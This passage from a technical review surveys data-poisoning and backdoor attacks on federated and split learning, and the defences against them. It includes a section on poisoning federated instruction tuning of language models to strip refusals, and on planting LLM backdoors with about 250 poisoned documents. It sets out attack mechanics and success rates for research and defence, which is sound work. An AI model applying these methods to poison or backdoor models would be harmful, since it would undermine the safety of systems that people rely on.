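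Poisoned data failed entirely in two other tests. In one, a single malicious client took part in a single round. A forged update gave the backdoor a success rate of almost 100%, while poisoned data did not introduce it. The other test used BadNets, the attack that stamps a fixed pattern on pictures. The model classified 10% of the stamped pictures as birds, the rate expected without an attack because a tenth of the pictures show birds.

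The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The attackers who poisoned data could also choose their own learning rate and number of passes, so their attack did not strictly rely on data alone. But 100 rounds is a short test for an attack that works gradually, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported the average success over those rounds instead of the success at the end.

The failed attack by Bhagoji and colleagues was even harder to achieve with poisoned data. The attacker trained on 1,000 mislabelled copies, either identical or slightly noisy, of an image of one ordinary sandal, while the nine honest clients held about 5,400 correctly labelled sandal images. All ten clients took part in every round, and training stopped when the model reached 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds, whichever came first. The failure shows how well honest clients protect common inputs, but it is weak evidence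 that they protect rare ones.

Averaging also contributed to that failure. In a test where the server used the coordinate-wise median instead, the researchers trained the malicious client only on the mislabelled picture and did not multiply its update. The model gave the wrong answer with confidence near 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. A dataset containing only copies of that picture could produce a similar update, although the attacker in this test also controlled the training procedure.

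### What norm clipping showed

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) questioned whether even forged updates could plant a lasting backdoor. They used EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 people, and the server picked 30 of these writers per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike earlier researchers, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

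They compared attackers who controlled 3.3% and 0.33% of clients, and the backdoor became less successful once the share fell below 1%. It also became less successful when the attacker targeted more writers, since the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more examples to correct it. Norm clipping, which shortens long updates, stopped the attack at a limit of 3 with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2.

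*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a reproduction in which, without a defence, the backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time after 300 rounds and ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. Clipping at a length of 5 and adding a little random noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to 16%. On a Reddit word-prediction task, clipping at 10 was less effective, leaving the success rate between 60% and 70%.

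These experiments used multiplied updates, which clipping restricts especially hard. An attacker who multiplies an update by 30 and must keep the result below a length of 3 can move the local model by only 0.1 before multiplying. Clipping does not change a poisoned update of ordinary length.

The results still bear on poisoned data, because if the best forged update within the limit cannot plant a backdoor, poisoned data cannot either. But Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might not be the best one within the limit, and they tested it only on inputs for which honest clients had correct examples.

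### Edge cases

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. They define an edge-case example as one whose input $x$ has a very low probability under the training data distribution, $P_X(x)\le p$ for a small $p$. Such an input can occur naturally, unlike a picture with an artificial mark.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They report that the dataset contains many planes but none in that airline's colours. For EMNIST, they labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The handwriting in those records differs from that of EMNIST's modern writers. In a test on tweets, they labelled praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

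Their "black-box" attack changes only the data. The poisoned client runs the unmodified training program with the same settings as every other client, on a mixture of edge cases and ordinary examples. The main CIFAR-10 test had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One attacker took part in every tenth round, so attackers supplied 1% of all updates. Training started from a model that was already 77.68% accurate.

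The attack succeeded under plain averaging. Norm clipping and the geometric median, a robust aggregator that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, slowed the attack but did not stop it. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly blocked it because training on the edge cases produced unusually long updates, although Multi-Krum failed to block it in the test on tweets. The researchers plot success rates over training but give no final percentages in the text, so their results are hard to compare with the 20% of clients that Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed.

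Several further tests support the explanation that rare inputs meet less resistance:

- When honest clients held half of the edge cases with correct labels, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when they held 90%.
- Less frequent attacks took longer. Wang and colleagues tried frequencies down to one round in a hundred and found that a backdoor could still develop if training went on long enough.
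- Wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrow ones, presumably because they have room to learn an exception without disturbing anything else. Narrower networks resisted better but were less accurate on ordinary inputs.

The attack's strength also depended on the share of edge cases in the poisoned dataset. The attack was weak when there were too few, which may explain some earlier failures. In the main CIFAR-10 test, it was also weak when the dataset contained only edge cases.

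Wang and colleagues also proved that a backdoored version of a network exists close to the original if small changes to the inputs can fool the original. Suppose changes of size $\varepsilon$ are enough to make a fully connected network misclassify each of $N$ edge cases. Changing a single layer can then have the same effect on the unchanged edge cases, while leaving the answers on ordinary examples as they were. The required change is no larger than

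$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is unrealistic for large datasets. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and not that training on poisoned data would find them. For a data-only attacker, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

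Edge-case backdoors affect few inputs by definition. This limits their harm but can concentrate it on a small group, such as people from one region who share a style of handwriting.

### A simple attack outperforms complicated ones

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues contradicts the earlier finding that BadNets fails in federated learning. The table shows success rates averaged over the benchmark's defences and several training set-ups.

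| Attack | Data-only? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Edge-case backdoor, enhanced version | No | 59.7% | 40.5% |
| Model replacement | No | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Neurotoxin | No | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| Alternating minimisation | No | 43.0% | 5.1% |
| Distributed backdoor attack | No | 39.6% | 63.3% |

BadNets also reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, to an average of 94.2% on MNIST (from 95.1% without an attack) and 69.7% on CIFAR-10 (from 71.2%).

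Forging updates may still be useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the complicated attacks partly to settings that need tuning for each dataset and training method, so an attacker who tuned them might do better. But the ranking shows that an attacker can plant backdoors reliably without modifying the client software.

Client participation probably explains much of the difference from 2018. In the benchmark, every client took part in every round, so there were no rounds without poisoned clients in which the backdoor could fade. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server picked only a tenth of the clients each round. The benchmark is therefore closer to a federation of hospitals than to one of phones.

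On MNIST, BadNets succeeded about 90% of the time when clients had different mixtures of digits, compared with 50% to 63% when all had the same mixture. One plausible reason is that differences between clients' data make poisoned updates harder to detect. These differences had much less effect on CIFAR-10.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how long a backdoor lasts by forging one update and then letting only honest clients train the model. Their results are relevant to poisoned data because honest training also erases backdoors planted that way. But the results may overstate how long a data-only backdoor would last, because the attacker lowered the learning rate to make the forged backdoor more durable.

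Backdoors on unusual inputs lasted longer. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of striped walls, perhaps because green cars resemble more of the honest clients' pictures. In word prediction, backdoors that relied on a common phrase or ended in a fairly rare word faded quickly, though one of them still worked for more than 20 rounds.

The structure of the word-prediction model made rare phrases better triggers. About 94% of its parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. If honest users never typed the words in the trigger, their training did not change those embeddings.

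A data-only attacker often does not need a durable backdoor, because poisoned examples that stay on a client renew the backdoor whenever the server picks that client. Durability matters more when the poisoned client is a phone that takes part once than when it is an institution that takes part in every round.

### Language models trained by many clients

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Organisations that don't want to share their examples can do this jointly through federated learning. A safe model should also learn to refuse some requests, and this refusal behaviour gives the attacker a new target.

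In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The clients otherwise followed the normal training procedure, so the attack relied only on poisoned data. The aim was to make the model stop refusing harmful requests while still handling ordinary ones normally. This resembles a semantic backdoor, except that anyone can trigger it by making a harmful request. A safety test would therefore reveal it, unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger.

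In tests with four sets of honest training data, the attack lowered the rate of safe answers by up to 70%. Six existing defences raised it by at most four percentage points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike and defences that compare updates cannot separate them. Honest clients whose data contains only ordinary requests also provide no examples of refusal to counteract the attack.

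Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the finished model. After combining the updates, the server trained the model for a few more steps on ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. A language model could generate these examples. The extra training raised the rate of safe answers by up to 69 percentage points, sometimes above that of a model trained without attackers. The server does not need to see individual updates, so this defence should also work with secure aggregation.

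That repair is possible because the organisers know which behaviour to correct, so they can write refusals to harmful requests. They cannot easily write examples that contradict a secret trigger, so the result gives little evidence about whether the same method would remove a backdoor such as BadNets.

The number of compromised clients can make a sudden difference to backdoors with a trigger. *FedGraph*, a study of federated fine-tuning published in 2026, includes a test of BadNets on language models under plain averaging. *FedGraph* (2026) reports these success rates, alongside the share of compromised clients that its own defence detected:

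| Compromised clients | Success under plain averaging | Detected by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The defence's false-alarm rates suggest that there were ten clients. If so, compromising 20% of clients had little effect, but 30% was enough to plant the backdoor. When only one client was compromised, the defence usually missed it, but the defence still reduced the backdoor's success to zero in all three cases. An attacker who controls few clients is therefore harder to detect but also has less effect.

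Poison spread thinly over many clients may be more dangerous. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoning 2% of the data per client gave the backdoor a success rate above 70% and barely reduced ordinary performance. Poisoning 10% of the data on a modest fraction of clients was enough for a highly effective backdoor.

A federated model could acquire a backdoor without any malicious client. If several honest organisations collect training text from the same contaminated source, their datasets will contain the same trigger. Averaging cancels differences between clients but preserves whatever their updates have in common, so it would not dilute a backdoor that they all learn. Defences that look for unusual clients may also find none.

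### Would 250 documents be enough?

Experiments on centrally trained language models suggest that an attacker may need little poisoned text to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned text to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

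With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples affected the attack's success far more than the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

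There are reasons to doubt that the same rule holds in federated learning. If it did, adding honest clients would give little protection. In central training, every poisoned document changes the one shared model, and training on later documents builds on that change. In federated learning, a poisoned client changes only its own copy. That copy may take many steps in the attacker's direction, but if 100 equally weighted clients take part, the server's averaging reduces the change to a hundredth of its size, so the attacker's share of each round matters directly.

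Central training also averages gradients, across the examples in a batch, so averaging alone does not determine whether poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a federated model. But Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Poisoned clients in the same round train in parallel, and the server combines their updates into one step. If Souly and colleagues are right, ten poisoned clients in one round may achieve less than one poisoned client in each of ten rounds.

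Central training also uses every poisoned document, whereas a federated server may never pick the clients that hold them. Suppose 250 of a million phones each hold one poisoned document, and the server picks 100 new phones in each of 1,000 rounds. Training will use only about 25 of the documents, each through a client with 1% of the weight in its round.

For a small group of organisations, the comparison could go the other way. If one of ten organisations holds all 250 documents and takes part in 50 rounds, its training program will process them at least 12,500 times in total, and its updates will have about a tenth of the weight. There would also be no clean rounds to weaken the backdoor. Even in central training, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German weakened only gradually. The speed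 depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training data.

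## What changes when the model is split between client and server?

Splitting a network does not by itself change what it can learn from poisoned data, because the two halves together perform the same calculation as the whole. The training schedule matters more. When clients train one after another, nobody averages their contributions, so a poisoned client that trains late can have far more influence than it would in federated learning. The server also gains a way to detect poisoned data, because it receives the activations, and often the label, for every training example.

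### How one poisoned example changes both halves

If an attacker replaces an example $(x, y)$ with $(x', y')$, the unmodified client computes the smashed data $z' = f_c(x')$ and sends it with the label $y'$. The server uses the loss $\ell(f_s(z'), y')$ to update its own layers and to compute the gradient it returns to the client. Both halves of the model therefore train on the attacker's example, even though every step follows the protocol.

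In the earlier example network, the client multiplies its input by 0.5 and the server multiplies the result by 3. The correct label for an input of 2 is 1. If the attacker changes the input to 4 but keeps the label at 1, the smashed value doubles from 1 to 2 and the prediction rises from 3 to 6. The gradient for the server's parameter grows from 2 to 10, and the gradient for the client's parameter grows from 12 to 60.

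Flipping a label doesn't change the smashed data, so the server can detect the poison only by comparing that data with the label. It can't do this in the U-shaped form.

A split-learning server receives a separate set of activations for each example, while a federated-learning server receives only one update that sums up a client's whole training run. Neither sees the raw data. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, describes subtly altered inputs with correct labels as particularly dangerous in split learning because the server never sees the raw data, but that reason applies to federated learning too.

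### Why the last client matters most

In the original form of split learning, each client starts from the parameters that the previous client left. Suppose two clients train the tiny network on the same input, 2, each taking one step at a learning rate of 0.01. The honest client uses the correct label, 1, and the poisoned client uses 5. Before training, the prediction is 3.

| Schedule | Prediction after both clients have trained |
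|---|---|
| In parallel, then averaged | 3.00 |
| Poisoned client first, honest client second | 2.71 |
| Honest client first, poisoned client second | 3.26 |

Averaging cancels the two updates exactly. Training in turn moves the prediction towards whichever label came last.

The advantage grows with the number of clients. If each client's turn moves the model a fraction $r$ of the way to the model that would suit that client best, the last of $n$ clients to train has $(1-r)^{-(n-1)}$ times as much influence as the first. With ten clients, that is about 7 times for $r = 0.2$ and 512 times for $r = 0.5$.

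*Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* (2021) reports this pattern for honest clients. The researchers moved one client from the beginning of the cycle to the end and measured how much better the model then performed on that client's data. The improvement grew as they added clients. They saw no such improvement in federated learning or in SplitFedv3, a variant of SplitFed. They did not test poisoned data, but the unmodified program treats wrong labels the same way as correct ones, so a poisoned client that trains late should benefit too.

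A data-only attacker cannot choose when to train, because an honest server or a fixed schedule sets the order. If ten clients train in a new random order each cycle, a single poisoned client comes last in about a tenth of cycles. If the order never changes, the same client always comes last, and the organisers can choose a client they trust for that position.

The order in which clients train matters less when honest clients have no examples that contradict the poison. In *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), ten clients, two of them malicious, trained in turn on CIFAR-10. In the undefended model, a red rectangle stamped on pictures activated the backdoor 100% of the time. When the attacker instead tried to swap the labels of two ordinary classes, the model gave the swapped label for only 22.7% of pictures from those classes on average, compared with 3.4% for a clean model.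 Rieger and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to honest clients' correctly labelled examples of the two classes.

A larger share of poison in the malicious clients' data did not always help. Their backdoor for cars in front of striped backgrounds worked as follows without a defence:

| Share of poisoned examples in a malicious client's data | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
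| 25% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 88.7% | 67.9% |
| 75% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 24.0% | 51.0% |

Rieger and colleagues suggest that if a client trains only on poisoned examples, the model learns a crude rule that favours one label, which honest clients easily reverse when they take their turns training. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore has reason to keep many ordinary examples, which also make the poisoned dataset look more normal.

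SplitFed averages the clients' layers instead of training them in sequence. But in its second version, the server still trains a single copy of its own layers on one client after another. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) found that a regular order at the server, such as a fixed cycle, caused less forgetting and more stable training than a random order. Organisers who suspect poisoning therefore face a trade-off, because a fixed cycle also gives the same client the advantage of going last in every round.

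### Label flipping in SplitFed

Ismail and Shukla tested their three label-flipping attacks on two tasks. In one, ten clients trained a network of ten dense layers on MNIST digits. In the other, five clients trained a smaller convolutional network to sort electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings into five types of heartbeat. The researchers compared two cut layers for each network and made 20% or 40% of the clients malicious (one or two clients in the ECG task).

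The untargeted attack gave every example on a malicious client the same label. The targeted and distance-based attacks relabelled only one class, and the distance-based attack used the distance between inputs to set the new label. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Task and cut layer | Malicious clients | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
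| MNIST, after layer 2 | 20% | 96.46 | 95.92 | 96.13 | 96.09 |
| MNIST, after layer 2 | 40% | 96.46 | 89.86 | 91.35 | 90.77 |
| MNIST, after layer 4 | 20% | 96.54 | 94.89 | 95.54 | 95.37 |
| MNIST, after layer 4 | 40% | 96.54 | 86.06 | 90.58 | 88.56 |
| ECG, after layer 2 | 20% | 88.87 | 86.99 | 88.23 | 87.99 |
| ECG, after layer 2 | 40% | 88.87 | 33.87 | 83.19 | 76.67 |
| ECG, after layer 3 | 20% | 88.89 | about 75 | 87.42 | 79.77 |
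| ECG, after layer 3 | 40% | 88.89 | 26.50 | 82.62 | 75.46 |

With 20% of clients malicious, most losses were below two percentage points, much as in federated learning. The exceptions were two attacks on the ECG model with the later cut, which caused losses of 9 and about 14 points. With 40% malicious, the untargeted attack ruined the ECG model, but the MNIST model lost only 7 to 10 points.

The collapse on ECG data is larger than the label counts would suggest. If two of five equal clients give all their data one label, 60% of the examples of every other heartbeat type still have the correct label, so a model that fitted all the data as well as possible would usually be right. Instead, the attacked model put most heartbeats into one class. With the earlier cut, it found 97% of the beats that belonged in that class, but only 10% of the beats it put there were correct. Ismail and Shukla say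 the attack relabels everything as the class with the highest accuracy, yet the unattacked model had recognised this class worst of all. They also give only one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so the ECG result shows that two poisoned clients out of five can ruin a model but is a poor guide to how often they will.

### Does it matter where the cut lies?

Accuracy under attack was lower with the later cut in all twelve of Ismail and Shukla's comparisons. They attribute this to the client holding more layers, which gives the attacker more of the model to interfere with. That explanation fits an attacker who edits the client's layers better than one who edits only labels, because a poisoned example passes through every layer wherever the cut is, and the unmodified training program trains all the layers on it.

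In SplitFed's first version, the server trains a separate copy of its layers for each client and then averages the copies. If it averages both halves equally often, the arithmetic is the same as in federated averaging, so moving the cut should change nothing. The difference between the two cuts may therefore come from averaging the halves at different intervals, or from random variation between runs. The twelve comparisons reuse the same two networks and datasets, so they are not independent evidence.

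In the second version of SplitFed, the cut determines which layers are protected by averaging across clients and which the server trains on one client after another. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* reports that with very uneven data, accuracy rose as the cut moved later, and concludes that sequential training at the server caused more forgetting than averaging at the clients. By that reasoning, a later cut should reduce the advantage of a poisoned client that comes last, which is the opposite of what Ismail and Shukla observed. No experiment has compared the two versions of SplitFed under the same poisoned data, so organisers have little basis for choosing a cut layer as a defence against poisoning.

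The case for an early cut is much stronger against forged updates. Khan and colleagues studied the second version with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Their attacker knew the honest clients' gradients and sent the average honest update plus the largest disturbance that the aggregation rule would accept:

$$u' = \bar u - \gamma\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, and the attacker tunes $\gamma$ to the rule. On CIFAR-10 with a trimmed mean, this attack lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an image network, by 49.3 points in federated learning. In SplitFed it cost 41.4 points when the cut came after the third pooling layer, but only 9.1 when it came after the first. The median limited the damage better than the trimmed mean did, by about 11 points with the latest cut.

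An early cut protects the model here because the attacker can forge updates only for the client's layers, and the server computes the updates to its own. Khan and colleagues also conclude that SplitFed is more robust than federated learning, with accuracy losses about five times smaller. This conclusion does not apply to poisoned data, which still reaches the server's layers. It is also limited for attackers with altered software, because the attack they tested did not alter the smashed data, and they suggest that a stronger attack could use that data.

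### Poisoned records and edited activations

Smashed data give an attacker with altered software an extra point of entry. Let $\theta_s$ stand for the parameters of the server's layers. When the client sends labels to the server, poisoned data can produce the gradients

$$\{\nabla_{\theta_s}\,\ell(f_s(f_c(x)),y) : (x,y)\in\mathcal Z\},$$

where $\mathcal Z$ contains the examples that the attacker can supply. A client with altered software can replace $f_c(x)$ with any vector $z$ and so produce

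$$\{\nabla_{\theta_s}\,\ell(f_s(z),y) : \text{any } z \text{ and } y\}.$$

The set of activations that altered client software can send can be much larger than the set that poisoned data can produce. Suppose the client's layer turns one number $x$ into two activations, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. At least one of them is zero for every input. Altered software can send $(5,5)$, which no data would produce, and the server will train its layers on it.

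When the server calculates the loss itself, an attacker who alters the client software still cannot dictate the change to the server's layers. The U-shaped form gives the attacker more freedom because the client calculates the loss and sends a gradient back to the server. An altered client could multiply that gradient by 1,000, which with plain gradient descent would multiply the change to the server's layers by the same number. This is not possible if the client software is honest.

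The honest-server assumption rules out attacks by the server. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two ways to plant a backdoor from the server, and both failed.

### Vertical split learning

The distinction between poisoned records and edited activations matters especially in vertical split learning, where organisations hold different features of the same people. As an example, Shabbir and colleagues describe a bank and an online shop that train a credit-scoring model together. The shop may not know who repaid a loan, so an attacker who can edit its records cannot flip those labels. The attacker has to make the model associate a feature with an outcome while the labels stay correct.

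The best-known backdoor attack in this setting, VILLAIN, which Bai, Chen and colleagues published in 2023, goes beyond data. *VFLIP* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes its steps:

1. The malicious participant infers which training records have the label it wants.
2. It raises its own learning rate, so that the server's layers come to depend more on its activations.
3. It picks the activations that vary most between records and adds a repeating pattern to them, two positive values followed by two negative ones.
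4. It lowers its learning rate once it begins adding the pattern to the activations it sends.

With honest client software, the attacker can neither add the pattern nor change the learning rate. They could still search for records whose true activations resemble the pattern, but such records may not exist. VILLAIN's trigger is a change to the activations, so the attacker also needs altered software to activate the backdoor once the model is in use. A trigger made of ordinary features needs only a suitable record, such as that of a customer who makes a certain set of purchases.

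BadVFL is closer to a data-only attack. *VFLIP* describes an attacker who also infers labels first, but then replaces the organisation's features in records that have the target label with features from records that have other labels. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) reports that the attacker also adds triggers that are hard to notice. The replacement presumably makes the trigger more useful to the model, because the ordinary features of those records no longer indicate the right label.

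The attacker still has to find out which records have the target label. To infer labels from the gradients that the server returns, they must be able to read the client's messages, but they don't need to alter them. A clerk who can only edit a database can't read those messages but might know some of the labels from other sources. *SecureSplit* (2026) assumes an attacker who has a limited set of labelled records and can then infer the remaining labels. This attacker may either poison data or edit activations, so we cannot tell from a defence's success against them how well it handles poisoned records alone. An attacker who cannot learn any labels can degrade their organisation's features at random but cannot reliably tie a trigger to a chosen outcome.

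### SafeSplit: going back to an earlier model

Krum and similar rules compare updates that started from the same model, but in sequential split learning every client starts from a different one. Also, if the server finds only at the end of a cycle that the third client was malicious, every later client has already trained on a poisoned model.

SafeSplit checks the model after each client's turn. Rieger and colleagues designed it for the U-shaped form, in which the server sees neither the labels nor the last layers. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, can alter their data, software and messages, and knows how the defence works. With $N$ clients, the check has these steps:

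1. The server stores its layers $B_t$ after each turn and keeps the last $N$ versions.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each change, $B_t - B_{t-1}$, and keeps only the low frequencies. Rieger and colleagues expect new behaviour, such as a backdoor, to alter these most.
3. It adds up the distances between that result and the $N/2+1$ most similar ones. A high total means that the change was unusual.
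4. It also converts the parameters into angles and measures how far these turned during the client's training.
5. A version passes if it has one of the $N/2+1$ lowest scores on both measures.
6. Training continues from the latest version that passed, together with the matching client layers.

The basic experiments are the most relevant to a data-only attacker because their attacks consisted of poisoned examples. On five image datasets, SafeSplit reduced the success rate of backdoors from 30–100% to at most 3.4%. For swapped labels, it reduced the success rate from 22.7% to 3.8%, close to the 3.4% of a clean model. It also worked at all four shares of poisoned examples in the table above. In further tests, SafeSplit also blocked attacks that altered the loss to imitate honest training.

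Rieger and colleagues tried three simpler or older defences: Krum, a frequency-based method called FreqFed, and clipping with added noise. None stopped the backdoor, even after the researchers had adapted Krum and FreqFed to sequential training. They did not test whether letting a trusted client train last would be enough.

The selection rule disadvantages honest clients with unusual data. With ten clients, only six of the ten stored versions can pass each measure, so at least four always fail, even when nobody is malicious. After 50 rounds without an attack, accuracy was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. The average loss is modest, but the server could repeatedly discard the contribution of a hospital with unusual patients. SafeSplit does let every client try again in the next cycle.

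*ZORRO* (2025) moves a similar frequency check to the clients and has them prove, without revealing their layers, that they ran it correctly. The proof is useful against altered client software. If the software is already known to be unaltered, the proof is unnecessary, but the check may still detect poisoned data.

### HealSplit and TOFD: inspecting the smashed data

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) use the activations to find poison in SplitFed. Both assume that malicious clients may change one or more of the inputs, labels, activations and parameters of the client's layers. Both need clients to send their labels, so neither fits the U-shaped form without changes.

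HealSplit links each example's smashed data to those of its nearest neighbours and looks for tight clusters with few links to the rest. It replaces suspicious smashed data with artificial data from a generative network, after another network has checked that the artificial data match their labels.

In TOFD, the server compares the average and spread of a client's smashed data for each label with a running record of data it has accepted. If a client looks unusual, the server measures how much including it would shift the data of the trusted clients. The client passes if this shift is no larger than removing a single trusted client could cause. If the client fails, the server removes only the examples that lie far from the rest of their class. It then trains a separate model on the removed examples and pushes the main model's predictions away from that model's.

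The two papers report attacks on inputs and labels separately from other attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and data spread evenly. The HealSplit experiments used ten clients and the TOFD experiments used 100.

| Defence | Altered inputs, HealSplit tests | Altered labels, HealSplit tests | Altered inputs, TOFD tests | Altered labels, TOFD tests |
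|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.1 | 79.2 | 10.7 | 60.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.1 | 79.7 | 10.3 | 55.4 |
| Median | 46.4 | 80.4 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| Krum | 76.8 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 89.8 |
| HealSplit | 96.9 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 67.2 |
| TOFD | – | – | 92.9 | 92.7 |

In its own tests, HealSplit was far better than the simple rules. In the tests for TOFD, a paper that shares two researchers with HealSplit, it hardly helped against altered labels, and Krum did slightly better than it even against altered inputs. The way HealSplit builds clusters may explain its weakness against altered labels. It measures similarity between smashed data without regard to the labels, and a flipped label does not change the smashed data in the step where it first appears. TOFD groups the data by label, so a picture of a 3 labelled as a 4 has to resemble the other 4s.

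Krum's accuracy was within one percentage point of TOFD's against altered inputs and within three against altered labels. When the data was spread unevenly, the gaps were 2.9 and 3.5 points respectively. Much of TOFD's lead came from its higher accuracy on clean data. Attacks lowered Krum's accuracy less than TOFD's in three of these four comparisons. With uneven data, for example, altered inputs lowered Krum's accuracy by 1.1 points and TOFD's by 2.4.

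TOFD has a clearer advantage against an attacker who edits smashed data, reaching 95.4% on evenly spread data compared with 77.9% for Krum. A federation that trusts its client software mostly doesn't need that protection. Xie and colleagues combined altered inputs with edited smashed data when they tested the defences against more malicious clients and measured what each component of TOFD contributes. Those results don't show which components matter against poisoned data alone.

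The figures for altered inputs should also be read with some caution. Under plain averaging, when 20% of clients altered their inputs but kept the correct labels, the model did no better than guessing among ten digits. That is far more damage than most data-only attacks on federated learning have caused. Both papers define the attack as adding a disturbance $\delta_x$ to the input, without limiting its size. The settings for TOFD list an "image update rate" of 10,000, so the altered pictures may have contained values that no real picture has. If so, a simple range check might have stopped the attack, but neither paper includes one among its baselines.

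The trimmed mean may likewise have done poorly because of how the researchers set it. It probably discarded too few values to remove all the malicious clients' contributions. The median, which is in effect a trimmed mean that discards almost all values, reached 88.9%, while the trimmed mean reached 10.3%.

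## Do robust aggregators help when only data is poisoned?

Robust aggregators can protect a model from poisoned data, but they can also reduce its accuracy more than the attack would. A rule that discards unusual updates also discards updates from honest clients with unusual data. This loss is usually acceptable when attackers can forge updates, because a single forged update can ruin a plain average. Poisoned data rarely produces such extreme updates, so robust aggregators have less benefit against it.

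In the earlier example with five equally weighted clients, the four honest ones send −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.6, which average +0.20. Suppose the fifth either forges an update of +50 or trains correctly on poisoned data and sends −0.4.

| Rule | Result with the forged update | Result with the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.16 | 0.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.07 |
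| Multi-Krum, $f=1$, $m=4$ | 0.20 | −0.05 |

All three robust rules are far better than the mean against the forgery. Against poisoned data, the median is slightly better than the mean, the trimmed mean is slightly worse, and Multi-Krum moves the model in the wrong direction. Multi-Krum discards the honest client that sent +0.6 (score 0.41) and keeps the poisoned one (score 0.34).

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) reports the same failure in training. When honest clients held very different data and the poisoned clients resembled one another, Multi-Krum removed honest clients, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of attackers.

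### When the mean has the smaller error

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when the mean is the better choice. Their attackers change any share of the labels on some clients, and those clients then follow the protocol exactly. After every training step, each client sends a running average of its gradients. The analysis uses three quantities:

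- The compromised fraction $\delta$ is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- The heterogeneity $\xi$ is a limit on how far any honest client's gradient lies from the honest average.
- The disturbance $A$ is a limit on how far any poisoned client's gradient lies from the honest average.

Write $f_i$ for the loss of honest client $i$, $f$ for the average honest loss, and $\tilde f_i$ for the loss of a client with poisoned labels. For all parameters $w$,

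$$\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla f_i(w)-\nabla f(w)\rVert\le\xi,\qquad \max_{i\ \text{poisoned}}\lVert\nabla\tilde f_i(w)-\nabla f(w)\rVert\le A .$$

No finite $A$ exists for an attacker who can forge updates. For softmax regression on non-negative inputs such as pixels, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the largest length of any client's average input, where $K$ is the number of classes. The proof does not assume that the inputs are genuine, so the bound also holds for altered images whose pixel values stay in the normal range.

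The mean of all gradients equals the honest average plus $\delta$ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages, so its error is at most $\delta A$. A robust aggregator's output is guaranteed to lie within $\rho\xi$ of the honest average, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and on $\delta$. Peng and colleagues show that $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. Since both are larger than $\delta$, the mean has the better guarantee whenever $A\le\xi$.

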